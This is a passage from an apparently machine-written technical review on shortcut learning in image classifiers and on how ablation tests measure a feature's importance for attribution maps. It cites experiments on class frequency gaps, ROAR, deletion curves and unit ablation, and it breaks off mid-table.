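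Comparing several networks partly controls for visual salience. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and tests whether the rankings differ between three networks over a whole dataset. A watermark is equally bright for all three, so a consistent difference in its rank must come from the networks.

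## Whether a larger class frequency gap makes a classifier rely on a feature more

Yang and Kim assume that a larger class frequency gap makes a classifier rely on a feature more, but Zhou and colleagues doubt this. The question is about classifiers rather than attribution maps, and researchers can study it by training networks on data with different class frequency gaps and measuring how much each network relies on the feature.

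Such experiments have to keep two properties apart, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the class, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. If a mark appears on a share $p$ of one class and $q$ of another, equally common class, a classifier that looks only at the mark can reach an accuracy of

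$$\rho = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p - q|.$$

The 80/20 watermark has a gap of 0.6 and therefore a predictivity of 0.8. Another mark with the same gap has the same predictivity but may be much harder for a network to learn to detect.

### Equal gaps, unequal reliance

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so a network could reach 100% accuracy using any one of them. They then tested the networks on images in which the four features disagreed, to see which one the networks relied on.

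A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all classified images by colour almost every time. For the fully connected network and the transformer, predictions matched each of the other features no more often than the 33% expected by chance with three classes. When colour was left out, predictions followed size instead. The ranking of features hardly varied across ten random starts.

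To measure how hard each feature was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels from that feature. The network needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet also preferred the features in this order.

A perfectly predictive feature can become harder to read from a network's internal activations during training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured this by training a linear classifier to predict a feature from those activations. When colour and shape both determined the label, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was less readable in some layers than it had been before training. Colour was more readable than shape, and shape more readable than texture, and the untrained networks already showed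 this order.

### Pairs of features in conflict

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, examined what makes a feature easy to learn. They drew ten features on a black background: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures. They divided the 45 possible pairs of features into nine training sets. Each set had five classes, one for each pair, and every feature appeared in exactly one class. For example, one class might always show a blue circle with a triangle, and another a plus sign with a wavy texture.

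After training a ResNet-18 on each set, they tested it on all 45 pairs, most of which it had never seen. An image with the blue circle and the plus sign forces a choice between two classes. The preference score of a feature $A$ is

$$\text{preference}(A) = \frac{\text{test images with } A \text{ that the network assigns to } A\text{'s class}}{\text{all test images with } A},$$

averaged over the nine sets and five training runs.

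The score rose with the number of pixels the feature covered. When Wolff and Wolff made the large features small and the small ones large, the ranking reversed. At equal pixel counts, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. The other two studies found a strong preference for colour, but neither controlled for pixel counts. An object shows its colour at every pixel and its shape only along the outline, which may explain that preference.

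Noise lowered the score, whether it came from random variation in the blue circle's hue or from overlap between classes. As the blue circle became greener, the networks' preference for both the blue and the green circle fell, with correlations of about −0.9.

They also varied the share of a class's images that contained the blue circle. No other class in the same training set had the circle, so this share equals the class frequency gap. The preference score fell roughly linearly with the share. This supports the expectation that a classifier relies on a feature more when the gap is larger, at least for simple features on a plain background. However, the circle's prevalence fell along with the gap, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

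The score also depends on the test images. Wolff and Wolff showed this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a set of pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the network chose either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 21% of the time. For the same network, this figure rose to 66% when they masked the texture outside the object, and to 88% when they also halved the object's size. A measurement of reliance therefore holds for a particular kind of image, and shrinking a dominant feature may leave it with little influence.

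### When a less predictive feature wins

Hermann and Lampinen compared an easy feature with a harder but sometimes more reliable one. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones rather than images. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of the list. The hard feature, in the second half, depended on whether two values differed, so neither value was informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time in every condition, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%.

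Reliance on one feature was measured by testing the network on data where the other was useless. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. By the time the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, although the hard feature was still right more often. The network therefore relied more on a feature with a class frequency gap of 0.6 than on one with a gap of 0.8.

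Three years later, Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. Each of their inputs combined a "core" feature $z_c$, with a fixed predictivity of 0.9, and a "shortcut" feature $z_s$, with a predictivity between 0.5 and 0.9. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number before adding the two together. They then tested each network on $n$ evenly spaced combinations of the features and computed

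$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the chosen class. The result is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut can be statistically justified, so the team subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier and called the difference shortcut bias.

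When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. Linear networks showed almost no bias toward the more available feature, but a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

The same thing happened in images. Each image contained a square for the core feature and a circle for the shortcut, and their colours carried information about the class. A ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area grew from one to five times the base size. At four times the base size, it was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

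Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for the trade-off in very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If $a$ is the factor that scales a feature and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero, measured in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c.$$

A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$, and one of 0.8 to $\mu = 0.84$. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.8 therefore needs to be 1.5 times as available as the core feature to overtake it, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 needs to be about five times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so these thresholds are only rough guides for real networks.

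For more realistic images, the team used Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the team varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 misclassified many more birds on the wrong background, and the increase was far larger than for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour reduced these errors.

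The attribution maps also changed. On the same test photographs, they highlighted the bird for a network trained on large birds and the background for one trained on small birds. This comparison covers only a few images, but it is evidence that maps can reflect a big change in how much a network relies on a feature.

### How reliance grows with the gap

Truong and Truong (2026) ran the most direct recent test that varies the gap in steps, in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own border colour, which appeared on 50%, 80%, 95% or 100% of its training images. The second column of the table gives the class frequency gap, assuming the remaining images were split evenly among the other nine colours. The last column gives a reliance score from test images that showed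 only a border around plain grey.

| Images with the matching border | Class frequency gap | Accuracy without borders | Reliance score on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

Accuracy without borders fell by only 3 points as the gap rose from 0.44 to 0.78. It fell by 16 points over the next step and by 48 over the last, even though the last step was the smallest increase in the gap. Accuracy was no better than chance at a gap of 1. The score on the grey images, however, rose substantially between the first two levels. A network can learn to use a border when no other feature is available and still classify most photographs without one.

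Both measures have weaknesses. Images without borders may be unfamiliar to networks trained with them, and Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to removing features in general. Truong and Truong repeated training with different random starts only at the 95% level, where accuracy varied by about 2 points. This variation is too small to explain the large drops, but it could account for much of the 3-point difference.

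Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by blending a handwritten digit into the corner of every CIFAR-10 image, including the test images. They set the digit to match the class on either 15/16 (0.94) or 127/128 (0.99) of the training images, and this share equals the class frequency gap. The digit was random on the remaining training images and on all test images. It was either faint or strong.

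All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points higher their error rates were than those of networks trained on random digits.

| Network | Faint digit, gap 0.94 | Faint digit, gap 0.99 | Strong digit, gap 0.94 | Strong digit, gap 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 21.0 |
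| VGG-11 | 10.2 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 45.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 |

The added error more than doubled in every network when the gap rose from 0.94 to 0.99. For the ResNet-18 with a strong digit, it rose from 7 to 21 points. Making the digit more visible had about as much effect as this increase in the gap. In the ResNet-18, a faint digit with a gap of 0.99 added as much error as a strong digit with a gap of 0.94.

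Reliance therefore accelerates as the gap approaches 1. Part of this is rational. If the rest of the image is independent evidence, an ideal classifier that sees a mark multiplies the odds in favour of the class where the mark is more common by the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for an 80/20 split, 19 for 95/5 and 99 for 99/1. An 80/20 mark can overturn only opposing evidence weaker than 4 to 1, whereas a mark that appears in only one class can overturn any opposing evidence.

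This also explains why a gap of 0.6 had a clear effect in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. Their small networks often could not clearly distinguish dogs from cats, and the watermark's odds of 4 to 1 are enough to decide many such cases. A network that recognises the animals almost perfectly would gain much less accuracy from using the same watermark.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* puts this comparison with the real signal into a formula.

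In this 2026 paper, a genuine signal and a shortcut each partly predict the label. If labels are coded as 1 and −1 and the classes are equally common, the correlation between shortcut and label equals the class frequency gap. The classifier relies on the shortcut once this correlation exceeds γ, the strength of the genuine signal. The paper's model leaves out differences in availability (how easily a feature can be learned), which change this threshold. In Hermann and Lampinen's test, the classifier relied on the easy feature even when it was less predictive than the hard one.

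Other experiments also showed a threshold rather than a steady rise. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on a feature that determined the label, while a second feature agreed with it on 10% to 90% of the images. The second feature's readability stayed roughly constant, often below its level in an untrained network, and rose slightly above that level only at 90%. A feature that a network suppresses probably has little influence on its answers, although readability is not the same as reliance. The accuracy drops in BAM also changed in one step as more classes shared the dog.

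### Vision transformers

Vision transformers show the same acceleration, but studies disagree on whether they are more prone to shortcuts than convolutional networks. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a small white square to images from four collections, at a different position for each class. When tested without the square, vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates increased the drop in accuracy for all designs.

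In Tsoy and Konstantinov's digit experiment, by contrast, the transformer did better than two of the three convolutional networks. On Waterbirds with a gap of 0.99, the transformer's error rose by 17.9 points, slightly more than the ResNet-18's 16.1. The type of shortcut probably matters, since Suhail and Sethi's consisted entirely of position. They also tested only a perfect correlation, so their ranking may not hold for smaller gaps.

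### Exceptions, difficulty and training time

A large gap has little effect if the real task is easy enough. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that when the task was simple, networks did not depend on a misleading feature even if it was strongly associated with the class. Networks of a fixed size used the feature more as the task became harder, and larger networks used it less.

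Training examples in which a simpler feature disagrees with the label also push a network towards the real signal. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial data in which a complex core feature always determined the label and a simpler feature usually agreed with it. Stronger agreement hardly delayed the learning of the core feature up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement, but with limited data the delay led to worse results.

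When a shortcut feature agrees with the class label in every training example, the network has no exceptions to learn from. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in this case, a simple shortcut inevitably dominates a harder signal in a two-layer ReLU network. The same class frequency gap can therefore lead to different reliance on a feature, depending on how long the network trains and how many exceptions it sees.

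Frequency can also make a feature easier to learn, so predictivity and availability are not fully independent. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that form separate groups, such as digits with and without a patch. Networks learn the features of larger groups faster. After training, if the group averages are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight on a group's feature is

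$$w = \frac{\pi m}{v + \pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the training images, $m$ the distance of its average from zero and $v$ the variance within groups. With $m = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, raising the share from 5% to 95% increases the weight from 0.09 to 0.66. With $v = 0.01$, it increases only from 0.83 to 0.99. Here the effect of frequency does level off, because a compact group is easy to learn even when it is small. But $\pi$ is a share of all images, not a difference between classes, so the formula does not contradict the acceleration in the border and digit experiments.

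Equal steps in the gap are therefore a poor scale for grading attribution maps. A map that gives a border nearly the same score at gaps of 0.44 and 0.78 may be right if the network classifies almost as well without the border, but an equally small change in score between 0.94 and 1 would be a serious failure. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each network relies on the border.

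## Whether ablation measures a feature's importance correctly

The natural way to measure how much a network relies on a border is to remove the border and see how the output changes. All three views are based on tests of this kind. Yang and Kim removed the dog from bamboo forests, Zhou, Booth and colleagues based their lower limit on accuracy with and without the artefact, and Clark and colleagues took the watermark off whole test sets. But removing a feature means putting something else in its place, and both the replacement and the rest of the image, which stays as it was, can change the measured effect.

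### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test of an attribution map deletes pixels in order of their scores. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) sets growing numbers of the highest-scoring pixels to zero and plots the class score against the share of pixels removed. The curve falls steeply if the map is good. The paper then repeats the test starting from the lowest-scoring pixels, and this curve should stay high for a long time. The area between the two curves measures the map's quality. An insertion test instead starts with a blank image and reveals the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map makes the class score rise quickly.

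Ablation is hard to interpret because a classifier trained on complete photographs has never seen one with thousands of missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore explain no more than about 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost, and the rest came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

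A map can score well in a deletion test because it selects pixels whose removal disrupts the network's prediction, even if the network hardly relied on them to classify the original image.

### What to put in the gap

The choice of filling also determines what the test measures. An ideal classifier that uses only the 80/20 watermark gives a marked image a 0.8 probability of showing a dog. If an experimenter restores the clean photograph, the absence of the mark is evidence for a cat, and the probability falls to 0.2. If the experimenter instead covers the mark with a grey patch, and the classifier has learned that grey patches are not evidence for either class, the probability falls only to 0.5. The measured effect is 0.6 with the clean photograph and 0.3 with the grey patch, although the classifier and the watermark are the same.

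*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) shows how large the effect of the filling can be in practice. It presents SEAMS, a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a chosen output, such as the probability of one class. SEAMS adjusts a soft mask over the image for hundreds or thousands of steps. At each step, it fills the area outside the mask with a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same image, and compares the network's output with the original output.

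For a small vision transformer, the masks covered less than 2% of the image on average. Trędowicz and colleagues then filled the area outside the mask in two ways and measured the class probability with each.

| Image | Class probability with grey filling | Class probability with blurred filling |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
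| Mean of ten images | 0.682 | 0.934 |

The selected pixels seem insufficient for the spaniel when the rest of the image is grey, but nearly sufficient when it is blurred. Trędowicz and colleagues regard the grey results as conservative because SEAMS had optimised the masks with blur. But blur also preserves the scene's rough colours and layout, which the network may be using. The class probability for the fully blurred image would help to separate these explanations.

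The choice of filling can also reverse a ranking of attribution methods. Trędowicz and colleagues compared ten methods on a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with two fillings: the mean colour and ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. The table shows the area under the curve of class probability, with each method's rank in brackets. A higher value is better when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and a lower value is better when the most relevant are removed first.

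| Method | Mean colour, least relevant first | ROAD, least relevant first | ROAD, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 (1) | 80.2 (2) | 39.7 (4) |
| LeGrad (for vision transformers) | 56.4 (4) | 71.3 (8) | 23.2 (joint 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 (8) | 83.1 (1) | 51.2 (6) |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 (9) | 79.6 (3) | 55.1 (8) |

Integrated Gradients moves from eighth place to first when the only change is what replaces the removed parts of the image, and it ranks sixth when the order of removal changes as well. Results from only one of these tests could therefore lead a reader to recommend the method or to warn against it, depending on the test.

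ROAD avoids large grey areas, but it can put the removed content back. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this by keeping a random 10% of the pixels, spread evenly over the image, and using ROAD to fill in the rest. A small vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 28.3% when they kept the 10% that Integrated Gradients scored highest. The random pixels did better because ROAD could reconstruct much of the picture from evenly spread pixels, whereas those chosen by an attribution map are more clustered.

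### Retraining after the removal

Ablated images are unfamiliar to the original network, so Hooker and colleagues train new networks on them. They call this procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour. They then train five new networks from scratch on the altered training set and measure their accuracy on the altered test set. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels, and rate maps as better when accuracy falls faster.

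The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random maps on three large photo collections, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods that average over noisy copies of the image, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation were removed.

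These results are weaker evidence against the maps than they appear, because a retrained network can switch to another cue. Clark and colleagues' 80/20 networks relied on the watermark and had an AUROC of 0.92 on images with the same split. Networks trained from the start on images without watermarks still scored 0.90. So if a perfect map led ROAR to remove exactly the watermark, and the clean photograph filled the gap, the retrained networks would learn more about the animals instead, and their AUROC would be only about 0.02 lower. ROAR would then give the map a poor grade even though it had found the shortcut.

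Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more cautiously that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. In this report's terms, ROAR measures informativeness more than reliance, and it captures only the information that the remaining pixels cannot replace.

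Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration supports this reading. They generated data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the class is the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is noise shared by all features and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain the class. They fitted a linear classifier and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative features began to go. Hooker and colleagues count the early fall as a mistake that retraining corrects.

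However, the 12 features are suppressors. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the linear classifier uses all 16 features to cancel it. Deleting 12 of them disrupts this cancellation, so the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original classifier relied on them. After retraining, the four remaining features are enough to cancel the noise, so the retraining curve correctly shows that a new classifier can do without the other 12.

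Another weakness of ROAR is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map highlights a dog and the experimenter paints those pixels grey, the image has a dog-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise. A precise outline may therefore lower a map's ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that simple processing of a finished map often improves its score, even though it cannot add information about the network. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks and saw the same pattern with ROAD. The 2021 CIFAR-10 comparison fits this explanation, since smoothing one method's maps raised its results to about the level of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

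### Training with gaps from the start

Brocki and Chung train a network once, on a mixture of complete images and images with random pixels and small squares set to zero. Because the zeroed areas don't depend on any attribution map, the same network can be used to test all methods. This training lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.5% to 81.5% on the photo collection Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

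The table shows the area between the two deletion curves on Food101. Signed maps rank evidence against the class below neutral pixels, while absolute maps rank pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
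| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Squared SmoothGrad ranks first and signed Integrated Gradients ranks near the bottom when the network is trained normally, but the signed maps are far ahead when it is trained on images with gaps. Brocki and Chung's curves suggest why. When they removed the pixels with the most negative scores first, the class score of the network trained with gaps rose, as it should when evidence against the class is removed. The ordinary network's score fell at once, presumably because the damage from unfamiliar gaps outweighed the benefit of removing that evidence.

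This strengthens the suspicion that the absolute scores in the watermark study hide part of the effect of training.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove much less of the image. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and delete one at a time. If $d_m$ is the fall in the class score when patch $m$ is missing and $a_m$ the sum of the map's scores in that patch, the map's grade is the rank correlation

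$$r\big((a_1,\dots,a_{16}),\,(d_1,\dots,d_{16})\big),$$

averaged over all images. A grade of 1 means that the map puts the patches in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Beforehand, they train the network further on images of which half lack one random patch. The position of the gap is independent of the class, so its shape gives nothing away.

The additional training changed the network only slightly. A ResNet-50's accuracy on complete images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two different network designs. A watermark that fits inside one patch would be missing from only about 3% of the training images (half of the images times one patch in 16), so the training would probably do little to reduce the network's reliance on it.

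Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. Among those that work on any network, Integrated Gradients with random noise as its baseline did best, but it scored only 0.25. Grad-CAM and a close variant were the best of the Grad-CAM family. SmoothGrad made maps worse, and taking absolute values hurt the better methods. Without the additional training, Grad-CAM and its relatives scored higher than Integrated Gradients, so part of their lead in older tests may be due to images that were unfamiliar to the network.

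The choice of filling made little difference here. Rankings with random noise and with blur correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking from a constant filling. These results probably differ from the SEAMS results because the gaps were smaller and training used the same filling as the test. The filling matters most when large parts of the image are missing and the network has never seen such gaps.

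BagNet-33 received the highest grade, 0.797. This network scores small pieces of the image separately and adds up the results, so its attribution map is close to a direct record of its computation. Its accuracy was 68.4%, about nine points below the ResNet-50's.

### Removing whole parts of a bird

A square patch may cover only half of a watermark, or cover a dog's ear as well. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth draw the images by computer so that they can remove complete objects without leaving a hole. Each of their 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To delete a beak, they draw the same scene again without it. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on beakless birds. Each of these images is labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit.

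One study tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. One test compared the importance a map gave each part with how much the class score fell when that part was removed. Others checked whether the parts marked as important were enough to preserve the network's prediction, and whether maps for two species highlighted the right parts. BagNet ranked first overall, and a version of LRP for vision transformers ranked second. Integrated Gradients was the best of the methods that work on any network. All methods were weak at estimating how much each part mattered, even when they found the right parts.

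The two studies by Hesse and colleagues agree on BagNet and Integrated Gradients, which gives these results more weight than a single benchmark would. But Integrated Gradients did better with a black baseline on the drawn birds and with a noise baseline on photographs, so even a careful test on artificial images may not identify the best settings for real ones.

### Two cues that can replace each other

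Redundancy remains a problem even when the gaps left by ablation look familiar to the network. Suppose that every dog photograph has both a watermark and a date stamp, and that a network answers "dog" if it finds either one. The class score is then $w$ OR $s$, where $w$ and $s$ are 1 when the watermark and the stamp are present and 0 otherwise.

| Watermark | Date stamp | Class score |
|---|---|---|
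| present | present | 1 |
| removed | present | 1 |
| present | removed | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

If a network relies only on a watermark and a stamp, and either one is enough for the full score, a test that deletes one feature at a time gives both an importance of 0. A deletion curve that removes the watermark first attributes the whole score to the stamp, because the score falls only when both are gone. An insertion curve that adds the watermark first attributes the whole score to the watermark. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each feature ½.

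Testing a map by deleting one feature at a time can give a sensible map a bad grade. Suppose a network computes $f = \min(1, w+s) + 0.1e$, where $w$ and $s$ are shortcuts, $e$ is the dog's ear, and all three equal 1. Deleting each feature alone lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives ½, ½ and 0.1. The ear is last on the map but first in the deletion test, so the rank correlation is −1. The plain gradient gives 0, 0 and 0.1, so its rank correlation is 1, even though it assigns no importance to either shortcut.

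Whether an ablation score of zero is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. It correctly predicts that cleaning the watermarks off new photographs will not change the network's answers. But the developer would be seriously mistaken to conclude that the network ignores watermarks, because its answers will depend on them when a photograph lacks a date stamp. The accuracy that remained after Yang and Kim removed the dog is ambiguous in the same way, because the network could use the scenery once the dog was gone.

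Deleting features together solves the two-cue case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Sixteen patches have 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets. Hesse and colleagues accept single deletions as an approximation, arguing that any explanation simpler than the network itself has to leave something out. The approximation suits BagNet unusually well because BagNet adds up separate scores, so the effect of one piece does not depend on the others. This may account for part of BagNet's high grade.

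ROAR can reveal redundancy if it removes enough of the image. Accuracy holds steady while one of the cues remains and drops sharply when the last one is removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues measure it at several levels of removal. SEAMS can hide redundancy because it looks for the smallest sufficient set, so it tends to mark only one or a few strawberries in a basket full of them. If a watermark and a date stamp were each sufficient, marking one would be enough, and a developer might remove that shortcut without learning of the other.

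### Deleting units inside the network

Researchers also ablate parts of the network itself. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. A unit here is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map. They measured each unit's preference with a selectivity index,

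$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average activity for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one.

The selectivity index is related to how often a feature appears in each class. In the 80/20 data, a unit that outputs 1 when it detects the watermark and 0 otherwise has an average activity of 0.8 on dogs and 0.2 on cats. Its selectivity is therefore 0.6, the same as the difference between the two frequencies. When the watermark is equally common in both classes, the unit's selectivity is 0. But the index depends on the ratio of the frequencies, so it is also 0.6 for a watermark on 8% of dogs and 2% of cats, where the difference is only 0.06.

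Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. A unit's class selectivity hardly predicted the drop. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where deleting selective units did less damage than deleting others. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. They found much the same with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information about many classes. So inside a network too, how much information a unit carries about the classes is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it.

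Ablation also requires choosing a value to replace a unit's activity. Fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because units are more often at zero than at their average, since a ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that deleting a unit reduces accuracy on particular classes. They deleted a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it would barely have changed Morcos and colleagues' measure.

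For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because accuracy on some class will fall by chance alone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore also deleted random directions, which mix many units, and found less concentrated damage. Deleting more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) also found this relationship, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in magnitude, and many highly selective units were unimportant even for single classes.

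Some of those units may have had substitutes. If several units detect the watermark, deleting one has little effect, just as removing one of two redundant cues from the image does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues deleted units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Deleting five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting the same number of random units did almost nothing. In a study by Amjad and colleagues, described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), single deletions confirmed Morcos's result, but joint deletions suggested that selectivity is mildly useful. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark should therefore delete the units that respond to it as a group and check the effect on the classes in which the watermark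 is common.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed units' selectivity during training instead of deleting units. They added the average selectivity of all units, with an adjustable weight, to the quantity that training optimises, so they could raise or lower it. Reducing the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.57% to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was still as good as without the intervention. Raising selectivity always lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting. They also found that reducing selectivity in individual units reduced it in combinations of units, rather than shifting it there.

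These experiments show that a network can classify images well without strongly selective units, but not that an existing network would still do so if its selective units were removed. Like ROAR, they compare networks that could learn another solution during training. A network trained in the ordinary way may still need its bed unit to recognise a youth hostel.

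## Whether comparing maps across classes separates shared features from distinctive ones

Many deletion tests measure how far a single class score falls, and most attribution maps explain a single class score. But a classifier's answer depends on which class has the highest score. A feature that raises the scores for "dog" and "cat" equally can stand out on the map for "dog" without helping the classifier distinguish dogs from cats.

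### Explaining a score or explaining a choice

Suppose that dogs and cats in a dataset wear collars equally often, but only the dogs have long muzzles. A linear classifier detects the collar ($c$) and the muzzle ($m$) and computes

$$s_{\text{dog}} = 3c + 2m, \qquad s_{\text{cat}} = 3c.$$

For a dog with a collar, $c = m = 1$ and the scores are 5 and 3. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, uses only the differences between them:

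$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{dog}} - s_{\text{cat}})}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

The table shows the gradient times input maps for both classes and the effect of removing each feature.

| Feature | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" | Difference | Fall in P(dog) after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
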